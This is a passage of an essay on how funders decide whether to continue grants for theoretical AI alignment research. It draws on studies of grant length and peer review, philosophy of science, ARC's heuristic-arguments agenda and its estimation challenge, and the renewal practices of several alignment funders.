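Even if HHMI caused the whole gap, the long appointment was only part of the package, which also included generous funding, freedom from a fixed plan and a gradual end to funding for investigators who weren't renewed. The study is therefore decent evidence that such a package helps excellent scientists, but it can't show that extending a one-year grant to five years would help by itself.

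In 2017 HHMI lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, arguing that researchers would then take more risks. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this idea in a national survey of American research professors. They offered each professor an imaginary grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting two to ten years, and asked how it would change their research. Only tenured professors became more willing to take risks when the grant was longer. Myers and Tham concluded that long grants work best when combined with job security.

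Longer grants also made the professors less concerned with speed, but all these effects were small. When asked to choose, the professors valued extra money three to four times as much as extra time. The grants were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with real ones. Still, the result is discouraging for a funder that hopes longer grants alone will make independent alignment researchers bolder. Most of them have nothing like tenure, and they still have to look for money when a three-year grant ends. A promised exit grant might reassure them more than an extra year would.

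Researchers are probably right that risky work endangers their funding. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined which of 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for differences between investigators, grants and institutions.

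| Sign of a risky grant | Fall in renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Its papers were extreme hits or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Its papers disrupted earlier work in the field | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| The investigator moved away from their own earlier research | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| The investigator studied something unlike what others in the field were studying | 4.0 | 9.5% |

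The penalty was larger in newer areas of research and for less experienced investigators, and exploratory alignment grants often involve both. Novelty was associated with higher renewal rates, so the reviewers seem to have liked new ideas but been wary of risky ones.

The NIH may be right to renew risky grants less often, since some had failed and reviewers should take failure into account. But when it renewed risky grants, patents later cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer renewals. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that the penalty for risk may be too high. Their study can't establish cause, since it only observes which grants the NIH renewed, and it measures risk by how the first grant turned out. The findings still fit Manso's account, because researchers who know about the penalty have a reason to choose safer work from the start.

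### The price of a promise

A funder that promises never to stop a grant early, in the hope that tolerating failure will make researchers bolder, may then refuse to fund the projects that most need a trial.

*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models an investor and an entrepreneur who must agree on a two-stage project. If the first stage goes badly, the second isn't worth its cost. An investor who is free to stop will do so, but a "committed" investor will fund the second stage anyway, because stopping would damage its reputation. The committed investor asks for a larger share of the company in return. Some projects can't afford to give up that much, so only an investor who is free to stop will fund them.

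Two hypothetical projects each need $0.5 million for a first stage, which has a 20% chance of going well, and $2 million for a second. The first project is worth $10 million after a good first stage and nothing after a bad one. The second is worth $4 million after a good first stage and $1.5 million after a bad one. Both are worth $2 million on average, so an investor who has to pay for both stages would expect to lose $0.5 million on either. An investor who can stop after a bad first stage would expect to gain 20% × ($10 million − $2 million) − $0.5 million, or $1.1 million, on the first project, but still lose $0.1 million on the second.

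Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call the first project more "experimental" because its first stage reveals more. An investor therefore loses more by promising to ignore what that stage reveals. They also show that if entrepreneurs dislike early failure enough, competition to attract them may lead every investor to promise patience, leaving nobody to fund the most experimental projects.

This result is mainly theoretical, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf could cite only two early empirical studies in support at the time. Unlike the investor they describe, a grantmaker doesn't need a profit and can choose to bear the cost of a promise. They accept that universities and governments fund radical work in this way.

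The silence formula gives a rough cost for such a promise in the running example. Suppose the funder promises to pay for the $2 million next stage even if the first year produces nothing. If the agenda should produce a result every five years, the promise costs nothing, because the funder would want to continue after a year without results anyway. If it should produce one result a year, the promise costs about $0.77 million on average, since most such agendas with no results after a year are unfruitful. A promise to overlook three years without results would cost about $0.26 million even for the slower agenda.

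The arguments for patience and for ending funding early therefore apply to different grants. A slow mathematical project isn't very experimental in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sense, so the funder gives up little by promising it two years or more, and that security lets the researchers attempt something difficult. The funder should keep the right to stop funding a quick test on an existing model, because otherwise it might never agree to fund the test.

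The investor in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model must adopt one policy for all its projects. A grantmaker can instead set the length of each grant separately, provided it asks before the grant starts how soon the work would show a result if it were fruitful.

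## What counts as progress when the results are conceptual?

The silence formula assumes that the funder will recognise a result when it arrives. When the output is a new definition or a restated problem, the funder first has to decide whether it counts as a result. Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about whole fields, which is how anyone can tell that a line of research is making progress before they know how it ends.

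### Three philosophers on when to give up

Imre Lakatos observed in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) that scientists rarely drop a theory when a fact contradicts it. They keep a "hard core" of central claims and adjust the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if each new version only explains away the latest failure.

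Suppose the two researchers trying to define "accidental input" find that their definition misclassifies an honest but garbled request, so they add an exception for garbled text. If the exception only fixes that case, the work is degenerating. If the revised definition also implies that some unsuspected kind of ordinary text will make models misbehave, and a test confirms this, the work is progressive.

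Much alignment theory makes no predictions that anyone can test yet, so Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which is about mathematics, is more useful here than accounts of progress in empirical science. Its main example is Euler's formula, which states that a solid with flat faces has corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the formula can declare that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", or can find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube and so learn which solids the formula covers. When researchers revise a definition in alignment, a reviewer can ask whether they now know why the old one failed or have only excluded the awkward case.

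In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan measured progress by problems solved, weighing the empirical problems a research tradition solves against the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates. A conceptual problem is a flaw in the theory itself, such as a contradiction or a vague central term. Removing one counts as progress even if no experimental result changes, so the measure suits alignment theory well. But nobody agrees on how to weigh the problems, and researchers can always raise the count by dividing one small problem into several.

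Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, but they can reasonably pursue a newer one that is solving them faster. A continuation decision is about pursuit, so a funder can renew an agenda that it expects to fail.

Neither Lakatos nor Laudan gives a deadline for abandoning a line of research. Paul Feyerabend raised this objection to Lakatos in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). He argued that a degenerating programme may recover, so Lakatos's standard gives scientists a reason to quit only if it includes a time limit. But if it was reasonable to wait until that limit, it seems just as reasonable to wait a little longer.

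Lakatos discussed a case of this kind from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that every atom's weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5 times hydrogen's, and more careful measurement didn't bring it closer to a whole number. In the twentieth century scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, so Prout had been roughly right. A funder who gave up on his idea after fifty years would have had good evidence for doing so.

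Lakatos conceded that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record, but he still thought research foundations should refuse them money. A grantmaker can accept Feyerabend's point and still follow Lakatos's advice, because it only has to compare the next stage with other uses of the money, not show that the agenda cannot recover. It can use the break-even probability to set the time limit that Lakatos left out. The limit may be wrong, but the grantmaker can explain how it chose the date.

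### Signals that outsiders can check

A proof is the easiest conceptual result to check. Any competent mathematician in the area can check one, often within weeks, though producing it may take a year or more. Some errors go unnoticed for much longer. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the mistake. But an irrelevant theorem is probably a greater danger to a funder than a false one, and the mathematician who checks the proof may know too little about AI to tell whether the theorem matters. The relevance of a formal definition can be just as hard to judge, and the reviewer also has to try the definition on difficult cases.

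A prediction that an experiment later confirms is better evidence of progress, provided that the researchers wrote it down first. Anyone who can run the experiment can check the prediction. Such predictions usually come late, because the theory must first have consequences for systems that exist. A correct prediction is weak evidence when everybody expected the same outcome. Suppose a fruitful agenda would get a prediction right 90% of the time, and an unfruitful one 60% of the time because the answer was fairly obvious. A correct prediction then raises the probability that the agenda is fruitful from 10% to only 14%. If an unfruitful agenda would be right just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 50%.

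Use by researchers outside the group is easy for a non-specialist to observe, but it may come years after the grant ends. The funder should look for work that would fail without the idea, since a passing citation takes little effort. New grants, such as those to Timaeus, don't count as use either. A lack of outside use is weak evidence against a difficult theory that few people have had time to learn.

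A negative result can come early, because a single counterexample may be enough, and a specialist can usually check it quickly. People tend to read such results too broadly. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and many readers took these as limits on neural networks in general. A failed attempt is also easy to mistake for a negative result. Researchers can stop looking for a certain kind of method once someone proves that none exists, but they learn little from hearing that a team tried for a year and found no method.

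The first result is often a more precise statement of the problem, sometimes within months. People who work on the problem can judge the new statement by whether they would now agree on what counts as a solution. The more precise question may be easier than the original and have little to do with it. A group can also restate its problem for years without solving any version.

### How far to trust expert judgement

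A funder can ask for an expert's opinion at any time and get it within weeks. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy had outside experts review papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment theory group. The best evidence on how reliable such opinions are comes from the NIH.

Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications, and the reviewers' written lists of strengths and weaknesses didn't match either.

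However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some after revision. Reviewers who can easily tell good work from bad may still disagree about which good application is better. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) tested this in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, using real reviews of the full range of applications. When they looked only at the top of the range, measured agreement often fell to zero.

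*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 and found that reviewers' scores do predict output. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The pattern held after Li and Agha adjusted for the investigator's past publications, grants and institution, so the scores reflected something beyond the applicant's record.

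Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then reanalysed the grants with scores in the top 20% and found that, within this group, scores barely distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. These findings are compatible because reviewers have some information, which shows up clearly across 130,000 grants but is too weak to settle a close call between two decent ones. The studies also concern proposals in an established science. At renewal, an alignment reviewer has finished work to read, which should help, but fewer agreed standards to judge it by.

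More reviewers help if each knows something and they make different mistakes. If a single review has reliability ρ, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality, the average of k independent reviews has reliability:

- kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, an invented figure, three reviewers reach 0.43 and twelve reach 0.75. An alignment funder would struggle to find twelve. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time people work on the theoretical agenda it describes. The grant would presumably pay most of them. Their former colleagues can review the work but may share its mistakes, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that the work is right.

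The funder can also judge how the researchers think, including whether they raise serious objections before a reviewer does and whether they can name a finding that would make them stop. This evidence is available from the first day, and even a generalist can judge some of it, especially by comparing the researchers' current writing with what they wrote a year ago. But articulate people are easy to overrate, as the 0.1 correlation between venture capitalists' first scores and eventual results suggests. Careful people can also spend years on an agenda that doesn't work.

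### The Alignment Research Center up to 2025

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has published enough about its theoretical agenda to show what a funder could have known at different times.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI model to report information it represents internally. Suppose a model predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict a normal picture even though some part of the model represents the burglary. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the idea as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

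ARC then looked for a theory of heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving it. Such an argument treats things as unrelated until someone finds a reason why they are related. For example, with no reason to expect a bias, the best first guess is that half the numbers below a billion have an even number of prime factors. ARC hoped that arguments like this could explain why a neural network behaves as it does, and so reveal when it produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. ARC called detecting such cases mechanistic anomaly detection.

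By the end of 2024, a funder could have checked the definitions and theorems in several papers. EleutherAI, an outside research group, had begun experiments on anomaly detection. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had tested ways to estimate the chance of an output too rare to turn up in random samples. Two methods beat naive sampling: searching for inputs that cause the output, and extrapolating from the model's internal activity. The search worked better, but extrapolation was closer to ARC's theory. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, the team later moved to theory about simpler models.

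These were real results, but a funder couldn't have known how much they mattered, because ARC hadn't decided what would count as success. About three years after ARC's first paper on heuristic arguments, one of its researchers wrote in *Competing with sampling*, a progress update on 2025, that ARC had had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

Expert opinion was divided too. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, questioned, among other things, whether anyone could find the explanations ARC needs. One argument in ARC's favour that came out of the debate is that a search for explanations might succeed for the same reason ordinary training does. Training also looks implausible in the abstract, since a network can't memorise separately that apples fall, pears fall and so on, yet it still finds general rules. ARC announced the critique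 on its own blog, which is a good sign about how its researchers think but doesn't settle who is right.

What changed in 2025 was the problem statement. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ tries to estimate it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each failure separately, with about 3 million tries in total. ARC's "matching sampling principle" generalises this. It claims that for any type of neural network there is an estimator which takes the network, a short explanation of its structure and a tolerance ε, and which meets three conditions:

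- it takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging those 1/ε² runs would achieve
- it is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones

With ε at 0.1, for instance, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 100 random runs in about the same time.

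The first version had a loophole, because the "explanation" could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring good estimates, on average, across many randomly chosen questions about the same network. This is a proper repair by the standard of *Proofs and Refutations*, because it follows from the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to answer more than one question about it. But ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so outsiders can't fully check the principle.

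The new statement led to problems that ARC could solve. By the end of 2025 it had an estimator for a geometric problem about randomly placed half-spaces, and had extended it to some problems about random logical formulas and matrices. It believed it had another for simple neural networks with random weights, supported by experiments and a proof sketch. It had also made partial progress on networks with one trained layer. None of these results was ready to publish, so a funder deciding that month would have had a much better research question to consider, but would have had to rely on ARC's own account of the results. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an explainer from outside the group, valued the work for trying to set a clear goal for research on the insides of neural networks.

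### A public test in 2026

ARC has since published a paper on random networks and opened the problem to anyone. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited contestants to estimate the average output of random networks within a fixed amount of computation. ARC acknowledged that its methods beat sampling when the layers are wide but break down as the number of layers grows. It also wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

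In Phase 1, the networks had 32 layers, each 256 units wide. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, an announcement by AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. This doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithms, not the best that contestants would find in one round. But no contest result could refute that prediction, which is a weakness for a funder.

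The round produced a clear negative result. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, done partly with a language model, reports that the advantage of the organisers' reference method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. It also reports that four teams used calculations of the sort ARC favours in an unexpected way, to support other methods, such as by deciding where to sample or correcting a sampled estimate. The top entries on the leaderboard were unpublished, so the survey can't show how they worked.

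For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units and said they wanted to make ARC-style methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now an eighth of what it was in Phase 1. In *Everything we tried*, the one-person team 504aldo reported reaching about tenth place with such a method, so the change may have helped. Entries close on 17 October 2026. If a mechanistic method wins, that will mostly confirm what ARC had already found about wide networks, and the difficulty with depth will remain.

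Random networks are only a first step. An ARC researcher's personal overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), lists what the full plan needs, and most of it is much less developed than the estimators. ARC has spent little time on real-world data or on what an aligned system should aim for. Nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold, although researchers outside ARC were running experiments on it in 2024. The researcher calls the work on structure that a network learns in training "half-baked", and ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in that area. The researcher writes that continued failure on simple examples of this kind would be "a huge red flag".

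The table grades what a funder would have had at each date.

| Signal | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or definition | Checkable, but of unclear relevance | Promising, but unpublished | Good for wide random networks |
| Confirmed prediction | Weak | ARC's own tests only | Mixed, with the contest unfinished |
| Outside use | Early experiments on anomaly detection | Little that was new | Contestants adapting the methods |
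| Negative result | Modest | Modest | Clear on depth |
| Sharper problem | Missing | Strong | Strong for random networks, weak for trained ones |
| Expert judgement | Few independent experts | Divided | Divided, and mostly from insiders |
| Researchers' thinking | Main reason to fund | Good, with past gaps admitted | Good, with odds and warning signs stated |

A funder that insisted on proofs or confirmed predictions might have stopped funding the agenda at the end of 2024, just before its most productive year. Nobody knows yet whether the agenda is fruitful, so we can't say whether that would have been a false stop. In *Returning to ARC*, his post on coming back as executive director, Christiano (2026) gives the agenda about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist,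 but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical, which was also Matolcsi's concern. Christiano is committing his own time to the work, so a funder might reasonably choose lower estimates.

Christiano also expects that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose that half of all failures would become plain within a year, and that nobody would mistake a success for a failure. A year without a plain failure would then raise the chance of success from 10% to 18%, while a plain failure would reduce it to zero and save the cost of the next stage. A review after a year would therefore be well worth having, but only if the funder and ARC agreed beforehand on what counts as a plain failure. Christiano's post doesn't name one. The nearest candidate is the red flag about learned structure, which has no date.

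## How do alignment funders decide renewals in practice?

Most alignment funders seem to decide renewals through conversations, references from other researchers and a grantmaker's own opinion of the earlier work. A written agreement on what counts as failure would be unusual. Funders' descriptions of their process go out of date quickly because staff, budgets and even whole funds change, so the date of each description matters.

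### Light check-ins and a second investigation

Open Philanthropy at first expected to review every grant in depth and publish what it found. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that it had dropped the plan because many of its grants were long shots that would probably fail even if the funder had reasoned well and the grantee did good work. Davis concluded that closely tracking each grant "isn't very informative".

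A staff member spoke to each grantee about every six months to ask what was working, what wasn't and what came next. Staff recorded "updates", "lessons" and "impact" from these calls. An update was any news, such as a new paper, that changed how much good they expected the grant to do. A lesson was a change in how the investigator thought about grantmaking. If a grant with a 50% chance of success failed, that was an update but not necessarily a lesson. Impact meant the grant had made the world better or worse.

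The calls were central to renewal decisions, although they rarely produced clear evidence of success or failure. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for three American policy and advocacy groups after check-ins that found no major updates. Renewing on that basis is reasonable if nobody expected clear results within one grant period, as with slow theoretical work.

In another of Davis's examples, Open Philanthropy funded a programme that aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States in 2016, but the programme helped only 58. American farmers were less interested than Open Philanthropy had expected, and the visa process was harder, so it didn't renew the grant. Two of the participating farms later secured visas for 59 Haitians. The decision may have been a false stop, or the work may no longer have needed the money.

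By 2018 Open Philanthropy also had a shorter procedure for renewals. The investigator skipped an early approval step, tried to answer the questions they had raised before the first grant, and scored the predictions they had made at the time. They then decided whether more work was worthwhile and whether the strategy should change. Writing the questions before seeing any results made it harder to change the standard afterwards.

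Scored predictions, even accurate ones, are of limited help in deciding renewals. Suppose the investigator of the "accidental input" grant had predicted a 24% chance of a definition by month 12. If no definition appears, the forecast looks good, but the funder still can't tell from it whether to renew. In the earlier worked example, 76% of agendas missed the milestone, and the funder was still right to stop them. The investigator also needs to have estimated how much likelier a fruitful agenda was to meet the milestone than an unfruitful one.

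In its 2025 description of its grantmaking process, Open Philanthropy planned to check in with grantees about every six months by call or short form, usually instead of requiring formal reports. When a grant ended, grantees eligible for renewal went through another investigation. It was similar to the first but focused on progress since then, and could sometimes be faster.

Coefficient Giving typically took one to three months to investigate a first grant, then one or two weeks to decide. In 2023, the median time from decision to payment was 23 days for individuals and 52 days for universities. If a renewal took as long as a first grant, an individual would wait two to four months and a university three to five. An individual on a six-month grant might therefore have needed to ask for renewal after two months of work. Coefficient Giving has since simplified its approvals, so the wait may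 be shorter in 2026.

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI teams were giving special attention to scaling up their best-performing past grantees and spending more of their time creating new organisations to fill gaps in the field. Neither priority obviously favours a theorist who is making adequate progress and needs the same modest salary for another year.

### Repeat grants to independent researchers

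The Long-Term Future Fund made many grants that lasted a year or less, so a researcher could need several in a row. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that in 2021 the fund stopped taking applications in rounds and began accepting them at any time. A grantee who needed more money could apply again.

The fund's managers often published their reasons. Their reports include repeat grants to three alignment researchers who worked mainly on theory.

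| Researcher | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction |
| John Wentworth | April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test a hypothesis about abstraction |
| John Wentworth | Late 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research |
| Vanessa Kosoy | November 2020 | $100,000 | A mathematical theory of AI and its alignment |
| Vanessa Kosoy | 2022 or early 2023 | $100,000 | Half of two years' pay for the same agenda |
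| Alexander Turner | 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power |
| Alexander Turner | 2021 | $30,000 | A formal account of avoiding side effects |
| Alexander Turner | 2022 | $31,500 | A supplement to a one-year fellowship |
| Alexander Turner | 2023 | $220,000 | A full year's pay |

For Wentworth's first grant, Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers, relied on testimonials from alignment researchers and on the response to Wentworth's online posts. Wentworth then published the post series *Abstraction 2020* with the fund's support.

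Wentworth's second project was about whether AI models naturally come to use the same concepts as people. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), Evan Hubinger, another manager, called this work very exciting but said he would have supported Wentworth anyway. He wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so that they could pursue ideas that others found unpromising. He also said two researchers at MIRI thought highly of Wentworth's work. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

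Hubinger also evaluated the third grant. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) reports that by then he trusted Wentworth to do open-ended research with no particular project. The fund passed this grant to a private donor because some of the work might have fallen outside what a charity could support.

Over two years, the main reason for funding Wentworth changed from other people's opinions of his ideas to the quality of his past work, and the plans became less specific. Hubinger didn't compare the results with the plan for the previous grant. This resembles HHMI's approach, but a six-month salary offers much less security than HHMI's long appointments, or than the word "tenure" suggests. Hubinger's statement might reassure a researcher after a bad year, but it didn't bind the other managers, and the fund is now closing.

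Kosoy's case was harder because Habryka didn't fully understand her agenda. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) first supported her, he relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all thought her approach was worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising. He was more excited about this grant than any other in that round.

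He relied on references again for the second grant, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). He still hadn't found anyone else who could explain the work to him fairly simply, and he didn't particularly trust his own guesses about what it would achieve. Her comments in online discussions suggested a deep understanding of alignment, though.

Kosoy had worked on the agenda for at least a year by then, but the fund had much the same kind of evidence as before. If it asked many of the same people, their second opinions probably added little to their first. MIRI's agreement to pay the other half of her salary was a somewhat stronger sign, since people can recommend a researcher without committing any money.

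Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Turner's research but still considered the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. The approach, which Habryka thought would be fruitless, had produced more insight than he expected. Results that surprise a sceptic are good evidence for renewing a grant. Habryka did regret that Turner's theorems about power-seeking were presented so formally, which led people to overestimate what they showed.

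The Long-Term Future Fund's clearest example of reading earlier output before renewing a grant comes from AI forecasting, not alignment theory. Before approving Tegan McCaslin's third grant, of $80,401, a fund manager read one of her earlier reports and skimmed a draft of another. The fund considered her questions ambitious and neglected and thought her evidence largely supported her conclusions, though she had very few data points. The manager also advised her to share unfinished work more widely, because independent researchers can get too little feedback and her research had received less attention than it deserved.

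Sometimes the managers said in advance what might happen after a grant ended. In 2019 Habryka renewed a grant to Roam Research, the maker of a popular note-taking tool, but warned that the fund didn't plan to support it again. He liked the product and thought it could attract money elsewhere, so the fund's exit was not a judgement that the work had failed. Bergal and colleagues reported that another project, an experimental tool to show what parts of a neural network do, would be worth renewing "if the results show promise". This milestone is very loose, since nobody specified what would count as promise.

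A grantee could also do everything the fund had hoped for and still be refused. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard because less money was available. According to Bergal and colleagues, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In 2023, the fund put on hold some grants that met the new standard.

These reports cover only grants the fund made, so they don't show how often it refused a repeat application or why. They also leave out some grantees, because 52 of the 327 between January 2022 and April 2023 asked the fund not to publish a report.

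### New judges every round

Habryka and Hubinger could remember what a researcher had done with earlier grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly changes its independent assessors, called recommenders, according to a copy of its applicant guidance in Granted AI's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application*.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, six recommenders review applications for the main track, and three more work on each of two specialised tracks. The fund doesn't describe a separate route for renewals, so past grantees probably compete with everyone else, although recommenders may well know their earlier work.

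A round takes six to eight months. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and the fund planned to pay successful applicants before the end of the year. A researcher whose money runs out in the summer would need other income until then. A Speculation Grant could help, since most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

New reviewers may notice problems that a loyal funder has learned to overlook, but each extra review is another chance to make a mistake. If each new panel has a 90% chance of backing a fruitful agenda, and one refusal ends the work, the agenda has a 59% chance of getting through five annual reviews. With a review every six months, its chance of lasting five years falls to 35%.

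An unfruitful agenda that each panel backs half the time has only a 3% chance of surviving five reviews. Repeated fresh reviews are therefore good at stopping bad work, but they can also stop a lot of good work, even if each panel is fairly reliable. The losses are probably smaller in practice, because another funder may step in and different panels often rely on the same evidence.

The Long-Term Future Fund has moved almost all of its applications, with the applicants' permission, to Lightcone Commons, a new programme that uses a similar process and plans a funding round about every three months. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that evaluators rank the projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore be enough to get a project funded if a donor trusts that person. Some of the old fund's managers will take part in the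 first round, so someone who knows a past grantee's work may still be involved.

The new Transformative AI Fund also accepts applications at any time. EA Funds expects the fund's grants to be mostly under $150,000 and rarely over $300,000, with a focus on new organisations and projects. It hasn't described a separate procedure for renewals. A theorist in the fourth year of the same agenda could need too small a grant for Coefficient Giving and have a project that isn't new enough for this fund.

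At Manifund, a grantee who wants a further grant has to find a regrantor willing to make it. Grantees can post progress updates on a public page, where other regrantors and donors can judge the work. One person's refusal is therefore less final than at a fund with a single decision-maker, although the researcher may have to spend time looking for another supporter.

### Monthly reports against milestones

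The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the most formal reporting terms of these funders. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for the 2025 round, UK AISI would pay grantees monthly, after each month's work, and each payment required a report based on the project's milestones. UK AISI would consider paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A university can usually cover a month's salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle.

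Each monthly payment is a small tranche, but UK AISI doesn't specify whether, to be paid, researchers must meet a milestone or only report on it. Researchers who found an impossibility proof instead of a definition of "accidental input" would go on being paid only if reporting were enough.

At the end, the grantee submits a final report, and staff assess whether the project has met all the agreed outcomes. If they applied this test literally, they would count the impossibility proof as a failure. Shortlisted applicants could try to avoid this by listing such a proof as an acceptable outcome during the four weeks they had to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by UK AISI.

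UK AISI also offers grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. Based on his model, Manso recommends this kind of feedback, but without a penalty attached. Under the 2025 terms, research sponsors may also take part in the meetings that monitor progress, so a grantee might hesitate to tell a sponsor that the central idea is failing.

UK AISI hasn't described a way to renew these awards, and it doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026. A strong final report might help a researcher win funding elsewhere, but it can't lead directly to a second stage. The reporting system is therefore much better suited to checking how public money was spent than to deciding whether to continue a grant.

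### When nobody has time to investigate

A funder may fail to renew a grant because nobody has had time to consider it. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads an AI grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, described this problem in May 2026 while trying to recruit more staff, after someone asked why several well-regarded AI safety organisations still needed money.

Muehlhauser gave four main reasons why a grantee that was performing well might have a funding gap. It might be seeking other donors to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or the extra work might be useful but less valuable than other grants. It might also have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff couldn't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Finally, it might be waiting for a renewal or expansion that staff wouldn't have time to investigate soon.

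Only the judgement about relative value reflects badly on the proposed work. Another funder that sees a gap in funding could easily mistake a review backlog for a rejection and decide not to help. If several funders did this, a staff shortage at one of them could end a good agenda that none of them had recently reviewed.

Small renewals are particularly easy to postpone because grantmakers handle such large sums. Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or over $600,000 per working week. A grantmaker who spent a week investigating a $150,000 renewal could have handled four times as much money in that time. One three-year grant would take less of the grantmaker's time than three annual ones, if the funder were willing to commit for that long.

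When Open Philanthropy was much smaller, Karnofsky (2015) already described time as its scarcest resource in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, and he preferred fewer, larger grants partly for that reason. He still saw a use for first grants of $100,000 to $250,000, which could let a small team build a track record over a year or two. But that record can only lead to a larger grant if someone has time to examine it.

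A critic of Coefficient Giving's explanation pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who distribute millions of dollars after a month or two. If that works well, Coefficient Giving could presumably do the same. Muehlhauser replied that his team would probably use most of its new staff time to develop strategies and find founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications. He also knew of reasons to doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. His answer suggests that renewals are delayed partly because Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend its time on this other work, which may well be the right choice.

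The manager who announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have missed. Both shortages matter for renewals of theoretical work. More generalist staff would shorten the queue, but they wouldn't necessarily understand Kosoy's mathematics any better than Habryka did.

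### Should funders use formal criteria?

In 2025 the head of an American AI policy group argued that AI safety funders make decisions without formal criteria. His criticism was about grants for governance work, especially political advocacy, and several of these funders had turned down his own group.

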